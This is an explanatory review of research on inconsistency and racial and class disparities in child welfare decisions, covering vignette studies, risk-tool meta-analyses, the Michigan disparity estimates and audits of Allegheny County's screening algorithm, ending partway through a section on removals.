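Researchers measure noise by giving many workers the same vignette, a short written description of a family, and comparing their answers. Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, gave ten vignettes to 49 Norwegian child welfare workers, who rated each family's care from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Agreement was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For some vignettes the ratings looked almost random. About a quarter of the disagreement arose because some workers were stricter than others across all cases. The rest arose because a worker might be harsher than colleagues on one case and softer on the next. Six months later, 44 workers rated the same families on separate concerns, such as drug misuse or violence, and the researchers averaged the answers. Agreement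 rose only to 0.54, and the increase could have been due to chance.

Workers may agree even less about removal. Gautschi (2022), in *(Dis)Agreement Among Professionals on Child Protection Assessments in Cases of Neglect*, surveyed 543 Swiss professionals about a single mother suspected of neglecting a toddler, and varied seven facts of the case. Differences between the cases explained about 32 percent of the variation in risk ratings and 24 percent of the variation in recommendations to place the child. The rest came from differences between respondents or inconsistency in their answers. Both percentages would probably be higher across a normal caseload, where cases differ more than these vignettes, which all described the same kind of family. Respondents tended to agree more about placement when the facts were more severe.

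Workers' general attitudes explain some of the disagreement. The Canadian Child Welfare Research Portal's *Research Watch* describes a vignette study in which workers who generally favoured removal rated the risk higher and recommended removal more often. Disagreement can persist when groups make the decision. In *The national child protection alert system in New Zealand*, 18 health service teams considered the same 25 cases, and the share they accepted for a child protection alert ranged from 48 to 96 percent. The middle half of the teams fell between 73 and 89 percent, so a few outliers account for much of that range.

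Everyone reads the same vignette, so any difference in the answers must come from the people answering. But on a real case, a worker can phone the school, visit again or ask a supervisor. That might make workers' judgements more alike, or less alike if some of them ask more questions than others. These results also don't show whether the stricter judgements are made more often about Black or poor families.

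### Checklists and statistics against judgement

Studies of accuracy usually report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later maltreated had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. *Predicting child maltreatment* (Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge, 2017) pooled 30 studies of 27 risk assessment tools and found an average AUC of 0.681. Actuarial tools, which combine the answers by a statistical rule, did better than clinical ones, which leave the conclusion to the worker.

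In the Netherlands, a statistical tool predicted better than the clinical checklist it was built from. Vial, van der Put and colleagues (2021), in *Validation and further development of a risk assessment instrument for child welfare*, report that the widely used checklist had an AUC of 0.53, no better than chance. Researchers then built an actuarial tool from only the checklist items that predicted a family's return to the system, and its AUC was 0.63. When Vial and colleagues tested the new tool on 3,681 assessments, its AUC was 0.68 for child protection orders, 0.62 for foster or residential care and 0.58 for new hotline reports. A tool's accuracy therefore depends a good deal on which official record is used as the measure of maltreatment.

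A later meta-analysis, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (2025), found almost the same overall accuracy but ranked the types of tool differently.

| Type of tool | How it reaches a conclusion | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical judgement | Worker decides, guided by factors from research | 0.751 |
| Actuarial | Statistical rule | 0.662 |
| Consensus-based | Worker decides, using a list that experts agreed on | 0.580 |

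The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The first result suggests that a tool can help a worker while leaving the conclusion to them. But the three averages come from different studies of different families, and only seven of the 27 tools used structured clinical judgement. Only one of the 27 was run by a computer, so the ranking is weak evidence about automated scores like Allegheny's.

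Both meta-analyses compare tools with other tools, including checklists that workers use, so neither measures how well workers predict unaided. The closest evidence on that comes from a series of British studies by Wilkins and Meindl, in which workers read about families and forecast what would happen to them. Nordmo and colleagues report that the average forecast's accuracy was close to chance and that workers overestimated the likelihood of bad outcomes. Here too, the workers had only a written description. An AUC also doesn't measure whether a tool or a worker makes more mistakes about one racial group than another.

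### How the Michigan study measures bias

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement between workers to measure bias in real decisions. It covers 206,570 hotline calls and 244,576 investigations in Michigan, where cases go to whichever worker is next in line. The state gave investigators some help in the form of a 22-question risk form, but many of the questions are subjective, and ethnographic research suggests that investigators often adjust their answers to fit what they already believe.

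The aim is to estimate the unwarranted disparity between Black and white children. The study counts a child as having potential for future maltreatment if leaving the child at home would lead to another investigation within six months. The records show this for children who stayed at home but not for children in foster care. The researchers get round the gap in the records with an identity that applies to each racial group:

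share of endangered children placed = 1 − (endangered children left at home ÷ all endangered children)

The agency's records give the number of endangered children left at home. The only unknown is the total number of endangered children, including those in foster care.

To estimate that total, the researchers use the fact that investigators on a local team take cases in turn, so over time each gets a similar mix of families. If one investigator never removed a child, the researchers could use the later records of that investigator's families to work out how many children in the whole group were endangered. They plot each investigator's placement rate against the rate of new investigations among the children that investigator left at home, then extend the trend line to a placement rate of zero. Many investigators remove almost no children, so the line does not have to extend far. The researchers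 estimate that 15.5 percent of investigated Black children and 17.5 percent of investigated white children were endangered.

The next table works through the calculation with invented numbers.

| Per 1,000 investigated children (invented) | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in foster care | 40 | 30 |
| Endangered and left at home (from records) | 140 | 165 |
| Endangered in total (from the line) | 160 | 180 |
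| Endangered children placed | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 15 of 180 (8.3%) |
| Other children placed | 20 of 840 (2.4%) | 15 of 820 (1.8%) |

The disparity is 4.2 percentage points among endangered children and 0.6 points among the others. Since 17 percent of the children are endangered, the weighted average is about 1.2 points. The study applies the same method to hotline screeners, because the phone system sends each call to the screener who has waited longest.

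| Decision in Michigan | Extra rate for Black children at equal potential | Relative to the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Screening in a call | 5.0 points | 8% |
| Placing an investigated child | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Call ending in placement | 1.1 points | 55% |

Calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Baron and colleagues published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in August 2024 with the same headline figure.

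The method assumes that investigators affect later maltreatment only by removing children. But a visit could also frighten a parent into behaving better, or put more strain on the family. Without this assumption, the researchers can still show that the unwarranted disparity in investigators' decisions was between 0.9 and 1.5 points, if potential for maltreatment is measured after any effect of the visit. For the gap to be zero, visits would have to lower the risk for Black children by about 5 points and raise it by about as much for white children, which is hard to believe.

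Most of the disparity is among endangered children. Calls about these children ended in placement 8.5 percent of the time when the child was Black and 4.5 percent when the child was white. For other children the gap was about half a percentage point. Baron and colleagues conclude that Michigan may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes. They cite earlier research in the state which found that foster care reduced later crime and improved schooling for children whose placement depended on which investigator they got. If foster care does more harm elsewhere, the same disparity could mean that agencies there remove too many Black children.

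The study also found that investigators were more lenient towards families of their own race. White investigators placed endangered Black children in foster care at a rate 8.4 percentage points higher than the rate for endangered white children, while Black investigators placed endangered Black children at a rate 5.7 points lower. Most investigators in Michigan are white.

These investigators were better at recognising danger than one would expect from the British forecasts. They placed 13.4 percent of endangered Black children in foster care, compared with 2.9 percent of other Black children. Among white children, they placed 7.6 percent of those who were endangered and 2.1 percent of the rest.

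### The hotline's share of the gap

Screeners account for between 13 and 19 percent of the unwarranted disparity in placement, depending on whether the calculation uses the placement rate for Black or for white children. Investigators account for the rest. Screeners' share is small because investigators place only about 3.4 percent of the children they see. Screeners send an extra 5 in every 100 calls about Black children to investigation, and 3.4 percent of those 5 points is roughly 0.17 points, or 15 percent of the 1.1-point gap in placement.

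A hotline score therefore directly affects only the smaller part of the problem. If a score had made Michigan's screeners perfectly even-handed and investigators had not changed, the gap in placement would have fallen from 1.1 points to between 0.9 and 1.0. A score could have a larger effect if it changed which families screeners sent to investigation as well as how many. The split between screeners and investigators may differ in Allegheny County, where screeners were also more likely to send referrals of Black children to investigation before the county introduced its score.

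A score for investigators would act on the larger part of the disparity, but it would not undo unequal screening at the hotline. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) finds that this earlier discrimination meaningfully affects policies that use algorithmic recommendations to eliminate the whole disparity in placement. It also estimates that investigators' errors in recording race hide about 24 percent of the unwarranted disparity in placement decisions.

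### The national estimate

*Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to 23 million investigations in 45 states between 2008 and 2020. The national data do not identify investigators, so the researchers cannot draw the line they used in Michigan. Instead, they calculate the disparity under a range of assumptions about how many of the children in foster care would have faced a new investigation had they stayed home. The lowest assumed rate is the rate among children who were left at home, and the highest is 100%.

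The resulting disparity lies between 0.17 and 1.66 points, with an average of 1.22 points, or 21 percent of the white placement rate. The researchers weight all the possibilities equally, so unlike the Michigan figure, this average summarizes a range rather than giving a best estimate. It covers only what happens after a hotline has accepted a call. It also includes differences between places, so the national gap is larger if Black families tend to live where agencies remove more children of every race.

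The gap varied widely between states. In eight, including Florida, Alabama and Missouri, white children were estimated to be more likely to enter care than Black children with the same potential for maltreatment. The national gap fell by 60 percent, from 1.9 percentage points in 2008 to 0.76 in 2020. Over this period, the share of investigated Black children whom agencies placed in care fell from 7.4 to 6.2 percent, while the share for white children barely changed. An agency that introduced a score in these years might have seen its gap shrink anyway, so comparing the years before and after is not enough to show that the score narrowed it.

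### Risk or bias

Other researchers, including Brett Drake, Richard Barth and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, argue that differences in poverty and underlying risk explain most of the racial gap. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Drake and others found in 2011 that racial differences in substantiated maltreatment were largely consistent with those in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth. Caseworkers do not cause premature births, so the similarity suggests that poor living conditions cause both sets of differences, though gaps of similar size can have different causes. The other main evidence for this view comes from studies in which the racial gap shrank or reversed after researchers controlled for income.

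The two sides are partly explaining different gaps. Drake's comparison concerns all children, while Baron and colleagues study children whom someone has already reported. Nationally, Black children were 19 percent more likely than white children to enter foster care among those investigated, but are roughly twice as likely in the whole population. Most of the population gap therefore exists before an investigator makes a decision. Greater danger at home could account for much of it, and biased reporting could account for some. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to miss abuse if the child was white.

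Once an investigation has started, the racial gap in removals is harder to explain by risk. In the national data, among children left at home after an investigation, agencies investigated 17.0 percent of white children and 15.3 percent of Black children again within six months. If investigators removed children in proportion to this measure of risk, they would remove white children slightly more often.

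The weak point of this argument is that it relies on new investigations, which are agency records and not direct observations of harm. An investigation opens only if someone makes a report and a screener accepts it. If people report Black families more readily, the records exaggerate the danger to Black children, and the true unwarranted disparity is larger than the estimate. But the measure also counts an investigation of a dirty kitchen the same as one of a broken arm. If the Black children who would face another investigation were in worse danger than the white children who would, some of the disparity would be warranted. Baron and colleagues got similar results in Michigan when they measured substantiation or later placement instead. This makes differences in severity a less likely explanation, though the agency also makes those decisions.

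Controlling for income has a different weakness, because it can remove the effect of discrimination from the results along with the effect of risk. Suppose children face the same danger whatever their family's income, but an agency removes 10 percent of poor children and 5 percent of the rest. If half of Black children and a fifth of white children are poor, the agency removes 7.5 percent of Black children and 6 percent of white children. A researcher who compares families with the same income will find no racial gap, although Black children are removed more often while facing the same danger. But if poor children really are in twice as much danger, the gap is warranted and the researcher is right to control for income. The comparison has the same result in both cases, so researchers need some measure of what happened to the children to tell which is true.

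There is also some evidence that workers reduce disparities. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, reports that social workers' decisions reduced the over-representation of Black and Hispanic families. Over-representation depends on each group's share of cases, so it could fall even if workers treated children in equal danger differently by race or ethnicity.

Poverty and danger may well explain much of the difference in which children come to an agency's attention, but the Michigan study is good evidence that they don't explain all of the difference in what the agency does next.

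### Class bias

Much less is known about whether unaided workers treat poor families more harshly than better-off families whose children are in equal danger. Neither the vignette studies described above nor the two meta-analyses report results by family income. The Michigan study's definition of unwarranted disparity includes harsher treatment of Black families that results from their poverty, so its estimates may include some class bias that the researchers could not identify. Adjusting for family size, the type of allegation and other details reduced investigators' disparity only from 1.7 to 1.6 points, but the researchers had no data on each family's income.

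Baron and colleagues note that their national method could be used to compare children by socio-economic status. They have not done this, and the data would make it difficult. The national file records whether a child's family receives public assistance, but they left that field out because of concerns about its quality.

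## What audits of the models and their data found

The Michigan study measured unequal treatment by workers. To measure how unequally a model scores families, researchers run it on past referrals whose outcomes they already know. Most of the audits below tested versions of the AFST that Allegheny County has since replaced.

### Accuracy and calibration in the first version

Two outside academics reviewed the ethics of Allegheny County's screening model before its launch, according to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. They approved the model, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives at the time.

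The developers' first estimates of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's accuracy were too high. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, trace the problem to two mistakes. Analysts had randomly divided the records into one set for building the model and another for testing it, so siblings from the same referral could end up in different sets. Because siblings usually have the same outcome, the model was effectively tested on some of the same information used to build it. The analysts had also chosen the model's 71 inputs using all the records, including the test set.

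The team, which included the tool's developers, then built a copy of version 1 without these mistakes. They used referrals from 2010 to 2014 that screeners had sent to investigation, and set aside 14,417 records for testing. The copy had an AUC of 0.74. At a cut-off that flagged the quarter of children with the highest predicted risk, it flagged 54 percent of those who later entered foster care and 20 percent of those who did not. XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.80 and flagged 61 percent of those who later entered foster care.

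The copy was poorly calibrated by race at the top of the scale. Half of the Black children who scored 20 entered foster care within two years, compared with 30 percent of the white children. A white child who scored 20 was about as likely to enter care as a Black child who scored 18. Measured against placements, the score overstated white children's risk relative to Black children's.

But this conclusion assumes that the placements were fair. If Allegheny's investigators removed Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, as Michigan's did, even a score that measured danger correctly would show this pattern. The researchers were considering recalibrating the scores separately for each group. That would correct an error if the extra placements reflected greater danger, but otherwise it would build the agency's bias into the score.

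Chouldechova and colleagues ran similar checks by poverty status and found no strong sign of predictive bias, a result they mention only in a footnote. This is evidence against the claim that the first model overestimated poor children's chances of removal, but it can't show whether the agency was removing poor children too readily.

### The highest score in the household

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, audited a later version of the model in *The Devil is in the Details*. The ACLU tested the version in use in July 2021, which it calls version 2.1, mainly on referrals from 2010 to 2014. Rittenhouse and colleagues date version 3 to July 2019, so the two groups may number the county's updates differently.

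AFST scores are ranks. Each number from 1 to 20 covers 5 percent of the child records in the developers' test data, so a score of 20 puts a child in the riskiest 5 percent but does not mean a 95 percent chance of removal. Fewer than half of the children with the top score enter care. In Douglas County, Colorado, whose tool uses the same scale, the figure was 35 percent, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

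When the ACLU scored each child separately, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. The auditors then gave each household the highest score among its children, as the county does. This raised scores for both groups, but more for Black households. The high-risk protocol would have labeled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households.

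Larger families are more likely to be labeled high-risk partly because one child's score of 18 or more is enough for the label. If every child had an independent 15 percent chance of such a score, the chance of a high-risk label would be 15 percent for a family with one child and 39 percent for a family with three. Siblings' scores are similar, so the real increase is smaller. Family size also does not explain the whole racial gap. Referrals of Black children involve larger families, but Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

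The county could show screeners the alleged victim's score instead. It does not, because a requirement that predates the tool has staff assess every child on a referral. The developers also described the labelling of one child as the victim as "somewhat arbitrary". Still, the choice of score affects how well the tool appears to work. The developers reported accuracy child by child. When the auditors measured it in ways closer to what screeners see, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences.

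They also questioned reporting a separate AUC for each race. The AUC for Black children compares them only with each other, while screeners have to rank all families against each other. On a version of AUC that compares children across racial groups, the model performed significantly worse for Black children.

The 13-point gap in high-risk labels is a disparity, but not necessarily an unwarranted one. The ACLU declined to use its measurements to judge whether the tool was fair. Its results show that a rule for displaying scores, separate from the statistical model, can change how often each group is labeled high-risk.

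### Jail, health and benefits records

Several inputs record whether anyone in the household has ever had contact with a public system, and these records never expire. A parent who once spent time in the county jail is still flagged even if the charge did not lead to a conviction. The ACLU found these records more often in Black households.

| Record for at least one person on the referral | Black households | Other households |
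|---|---|---|
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever eligible for a public benefit in the data | 97% | 80% |

When the auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation records, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Dropping all the "ever" inputs had the same effect. The auditors concluded that including such records is a policy choice that burdens families and barely improves accuracy.

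Dropping the "ever" inputs also did little to narrow the racial gap. Among referrals involving five or more people, the high-risk protocol would have recommended investigation for 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Without those inputs, the difference fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. Both results are probably due to the hundreds of remaining inputs, which carry much of the same information. Individual families could still benefit. Without the juvenile probation records, the share of families with such a record who were labelled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent.

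Health records provide the clearest evidence for Eubanks's argument that using public services raises a family's score. The auditors compared people whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history in the county's records of public behavioural health services. People scored up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had such a history, enough to move a family from 15 to the high-risk cut-off of 18. The comparison isolates the record's effect on the score, but it does not measure whether the children of parents with such a record were in more danger.

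The benefits figures need more caution. Nearly every referred Black household had a benefits record, so having one can do little to separate poorer Black families from better-off ones. It mainly sets apart the fifth of non-Black households without a record. The county also dropped at least some benefits inputs from the second version because the data format had changed. The Douglas County tool, by contrast, used public welfare eligibility data but left out parents' criminal justice records.

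More recent models use only data about poor families' medical care. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) describes a model that uses claims to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to identify maltreatment among children aged 10 and under. It flagged 98.5 percent of maltreated children but correctly cleared only 9.5 percent of the others. Its reported accuracy was 74.8 percent. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the children tested had been maltreated, so flagging every child would have been almost as accurate. Such a tool would also miss every maltreated child with private insurance.

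In *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* (2025), models built on Medicaid claims predicted foster care placement within a year, using earlier placement as one of the predictors. A mistaken first removal would still raise a child's predicted chance of another.

### Hospital injuries as a check

Hospital records offer a partial check on whether a score that predicts removal also reflects danger to the child, because an injured child needs treatment regardless of what the agency decides. Researchers linked the Allegheny placement scores of 47,305 referred children to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh.

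| Children with a hospital encounter, per 100 | Highest-scoring 5% | Lowest-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The risk scores were not associated with hospital visits for cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause. If high-scoring children simply went to hospital more often, they would have had more cancer visits too.

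Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, object that the agency would probably have intervened with high-risk families, which confounds the comparison. The hospital records end in 2015, before any screener saw an AFST score, so the score can't have prompted those interventions, but screeners may have acted on the same family histories that the score uses. The score's link with injury would look weaker than it was if the interventions protected children, and stronger if caseworkers took more children to hospital.

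A model in New Zealand gave similar results for a whole population. Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, built it to predict substantiated maltreatment, using data on children born in 2010, and then scored those born in 2011. The tenth of children with the highest scores were 4.8 times as likely as the rest to die in infancy after the first month, and twice as likely to be hospitalised.

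These results suggest that the scores reflect more than the habits of agencies, but they are less informative about race. A score could be related to injury in every group and still overstate the danger to Black children, so auditors would need to compare injury rates for Black and white children with the same score. Injuries from any cause are a better measure for this comparison than injuries attributed to abuse, because a doctor's suspicion of abuse may depend on the child's race.

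### If the score alone had decided

The most widely cited audit, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared the AFST with workers' decisions on discretionary referrals from August 2016 to May 2018, when version 1 was in use. It simulated a policy of investigating every referral that scored 15 or more and closing the rest. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the simulated policy and 9 under workers' actual decisions.

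The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analyses. Among other problems, an identification number in the original files sometimes covered more than one child. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with the county's corrected data.

| Share of referred children sent to investigation | Original data: Black, white | Gap (points) | Corrected data: Black, white | Gap (points) |
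|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (simulated) | 71.0%, 51.0% | 20.0 | 67.9%, 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score | 61.8%, 52.8% | 9.0 | 50.2%, 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the score | 52.5%, 41.2% | 11.3 | 50.5%, 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main finding, that the score alone would have produced a much larger gap between Black and white children than the workers did, held up. In the original data, workers closed referrals that the score would have sent to investigation for 22.3 percent of Black children and 17.6 percent of white children. They investigated referrals that the score would have closed for about 13 percent of Black children and 20 percent of white children.

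However, Chouldechova and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the tool was never meant to replace staff, and they ruled out full automation because the model does not use the allegation itself. The county's default applied only to scores of 18 or higher. Version 1 showed screeners the higher of two scores, one for placement and one for a new referral, and the simulation also used the higher score. Part of the 17.9-point gap may therefore come from the referral model, which the county has since dropped. For the high-risk default, which used the placement score alone, the corrected gap was 11.7 points.

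The choice of cut-off also matters. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because, in the original data, it would have led to about as many investigations as workers opened. In the corrected data, using the score alone with that cut-off would have sent 58 percent of children to investigation, well above the workers' rate for either group. They did find that, in the original data, workers' decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score alone at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

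The headline comparison also leaves out workers' decisions before the tool existed, which are the more relevant alternative. In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points after it. Workers reduced the disparity only relative to a policy of letting the algorithm decide alone, which the county had never adopted. If they had moved their own judgements part of the way towards the score, the gap should have grown. Perhaps they gave the score little weight, or departed from it more often when it was high for a Black family. A later randomised trial in Colorado estimated algorithm-only decisions and also allowed researchers to compare workers with and without a score.

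Whether the score or the workers made better decisions is even less certain. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was removed within two years or referred again within two months, and a decision to close as accurate if neither happened. By this measure, the score was accurate 51.0 percent of the time and workers 46.5 percent in the original data. In the corrected data, the score was accurate 48.4 percent of the time and workers 50.4 percent. The measure is also flawed, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew their earlier conclusion and no longer claim that either was more accurate.

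### Gaps at the top of the scale

A gap can grow or shrink with the cut-off even if the scores stay the same. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive a rule for this when an agency can act on only a small share of cases:

D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

D is the ratio of the two groups' chances of selection, t is the cut-off, ρ is how accurately the score ranks people by risk, and Δ is the difference in average risk between the groups. The table shows this model's results for two invented groups whose average risk differs by half a standard deviation. The cut-offs are one and two standard deviations above the second group's average.

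| Score (invented) | Selected at lower cut-off | Ratio | Selected at higher cut-off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking (ρ = 1) | 30.9%, 15.9% | 1.9 | 6.7%, 2.3% | 2.9 |
| Noisy ranking (ρ = 0.4) | 21.2%, 15.9% | 1.3 | 3.6%, 2.3% | 1.6 |

A more accurate score raises the ratio between the groups' rates. A stricter cut-off also raises the ratio but narrows the gap in percentage points, so a critic and a defender could each choose the measure that suited them. The AFST figures follow this pattern. In the corrected data, Black children were 1.36 times as likely as white children to score 15 or more and 1.56 times as likely to fall under the stricter high-risk default, while the gap fell from 17.9 percentage points to 11.7.

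Moon and colleagues tested the rule on 37,201 case notes about 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency. They used a language model, Llama 3.1, to classify each note by whether it recorded progress towards the family's goals, and defined a family's risk as the share of its notes that did not. Average risk was 0.443 in inner Toronto and 0.385 in outer Toronto. The ratio between the districts generally rose with stricter cut-offs and fell when the researchers added random noise to the scores.

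This is weak evidence that better models are less fair. The groups were districts, not races, and random noise hides any difference between groups, including a real difference in need. Noise also causes help or investigators to go to the wrong families. The result does explain why an agency that acts only on its highest scores should expect a large ratio between groups.

It also affects how to read Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis's audit of a New Zealand model, in which Māori children made up 69 percent of the highest-scoring 5 percent but only 61 percent of children known to have been maltreated by the age of two. They describe this as identifying too many Māori children. But a group with higher average risk will usually make up a larger share of the top scores than of all cases, even when the model is well calibrated. The 61 percent is also uncertain, because it counts only maltreatment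 that officials knew about. A second New Zealand study found that a model would refer a larger proportion of Māori children than workers did at the time, and its authors could not explain why. As in Allegheny, the model produced a wider gap than the workers did, but neither finding establishes which was closer to the children's real needs.

### Case notes and referral histories

Field and others found that adding the text of case notes to administrative data may reduce racial disparities in predictions of placement, according to Moon, Saxena and colleagues. This could happen if the notes explain a record that would otherwise count against a family, though the notes also contain the opinions of the workers who wrote them.

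Their own models, built on data from a Midwestern US agency, predicted poorly which families would not be reunited with their children. Because most families were reunited, the best model using questionnaire scores could be right 86.4 percent of the time while identifying only 16.7 percent of the families who were not. A model using topics from the case notes identified 35.7 percent. The questionnaire model drew on just 145 families, so the 16.7 percent figure probably rests on a handful of cases.

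*Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, a 2024 study of a Danish model, tracked the risk scores of children with at least five referrals, on a scale from 1 to 10. Children whom the authorities later removed averaged about 8.5 at the earliest of the five referrals and 9.5 at the latest. Children who received no intervention averaged 6.6 and 8.1. The model distinguished the two groups early on, but by the latest referral, the children with no intervention scored almost as high as the removed children had at the earliest. Their situations may have worsened, or the referrals themselves may have raised their scores.

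The Latin American model described by Galdon Clavell and Magaard scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Their audit found that it often scored children who were not in its training data. A model that is accurate for the families its developers studied can be unreliable for others, and testing it on the original records will not reveal the problem. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but it was never released. They first described the findings in 2026, without naming the country.

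### From scores to placements

Audits can show how a model distributes scores, which inputs raise them, and how well they match later events, but not how using the scores affects placements. For example, the ACLU found that the high-risk protocol would cover 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others. The stored scores would be the same whether or not screeners would have investigated those families anyway. If screeners would have investigated all of them, the protocol would add no investigations or removals. If they would have closed half of the referrals, it would add investigations for both groups, with more of them for Black families, and some of those might end in a court order.

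Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment, the oracle test, in which an agency knows with certainty which children will enter foster care. Even with perfect predictions, the agency would not know whether those children needed to be removed, whether help for the family could have prevented the removal, or how its own staff would respond to the prediction. Learning how staff respond requires evidence on what workers decide with a score and what they would have decided without one.

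## What changed in Allegheny County after the score was introduced

Allegheny County gave the score to all its hotline screeners at once in August 2016. This left no group of screeners without the score, so researchers have compared decisions made before and after that date. In the most detailed of these studies, published in 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap between Black and white families narrowed in both investigations and removals. The evidence is much stronger for investigations than for removals.

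Two of the study's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects, and they disclose an interest in a data consultancy. These ties are a good reason to check their results against other work. Outside researchers can ask the county for the same data.

### Comparing the gap before and after

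The study covers 79,725 referrals, made between January 2010 and September 2019, that screeners were free to investigate or close. A referral counts as Black if it includes any Black child, and as white if it includes a white child but no Black child. The study excludes families who already had an open case. The researchers stopped at September 2019 so they could follow every family for about six months before the pandemic.

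Their first method compares the racial gap in the two periods:

change in gap = (Black rate − white rate) after launch − (Black rate − white rate) before launch

This calculation cancels out anything that raises or lowers the rate equally for both groups. The result measures the tool's effect only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. It might have changed anyway, because the opioid crisis affected mainly white communities and because Pennsylvania widened its definition of child abuse and its list of mandated reporters at the end of 2014. The researchers adjusted for the type of allegation, the type of reporter, the number and ages of the children, and any mention of drugs or alcohol. They also found no consistent trend in the gap before the launch.

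Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) write in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to any other change in how the county screened or investigated referrals. But they also list several changes that came with the launch. For example, the county had generally required a worker to visit a household with a child under 7 before closing the referral, and it lowered that age to under 4 when it introduced the score. Nobody has shown that this change affected Black and white families differently, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule that out.

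### The gap in investigations

| Gap between Black and white referrals | Before the score (points) | Change (points) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 10.9 | −3.3 | 31% |
| Investigation, same score and similar details | 6.4 | −3.1 | 48% |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Removal within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 | 51% |
| Removal within three months, with abuse referrals as a control | 3.5 | −1.7 | 48% |

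To compare families with the same score, the researchers ran version 3 of the model on referrals from 2013 onwards, which gave them the score screeners would have seen if the county had always used that version. The narrowing also remained when they excluded families with another referral in the previous 12 months, and when they excluded referrals made by the county's own workers.

The overall gap in investigations fell sharply in the year of the launch and then partly rebounded. The 3.3-point figure is an average over about three years, so by 2019 the gap was probably closer to its old size than this figure suggests. However, the gap stayed down among referrals with scores of 18 to 20.

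The model may overrate the danger to Black children, so a narrower gap at equal scores does not prove fair treatment. The researchers also estimated unwarranted disparity, the racial gap among children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They defined that potential as whether a child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. Unlike Michigan, Allegheny does not appear to assign calls to screeners at random, so they could estimate only a range.

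Before the launch, screeners were 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black referral than a white one with the same potential for maltreatment. Afterwards, the gap was 6.2 to 7.2 points. The researchers got similar results when they used a new investigation in place of foster care. The later gap was larger than the 5.0 points that Baron and colleagues estimated for Michigan's screeners, although the Michigan figure covers all calls and the Allegheny figure covers only discretionary ones.

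### A default or a number

Most of the narrowing seems to come from the high-risk protocol and its default to investigate. Among cases scored 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points, about twice the average, and this is the part of the narrowing that lasted. Cases scored 13 to 17 better show the effect of the score alone, because screeners saw the score but no default applied. The estimated gap shrank there too, but by less.

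These bands do not match the protocol exactly. A referral that scores 18 on version 3 may have scored lower on the version in use at the time, in which case the default never applied to it. This probably makes the protocol's effect look smaller than it was.

If supervisors never approved an exception, there would be no racial gap above the cut-off, regardless of how accurate the score was. The Allegheny result is therefore evidence about the default rule as much as about the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other agencies not to assume that a score without a default would have the same effect.

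### The gap in removals

For removals, the researchers added a second method. Because the county must investigate every abuse referral whatever its score, these referrals can serve as a control group:

effect on the removal gap = change in the gap for discretionary referrals − change in the gap for abuse referrals

This method would subtract the effect of any other effort the county might have made in 2016 to reduce disparities, as long as that effort affected both kinds of referral equally. The comparison covers only 2015 to 2019 because the county had deleted most abuse records from before 2015.

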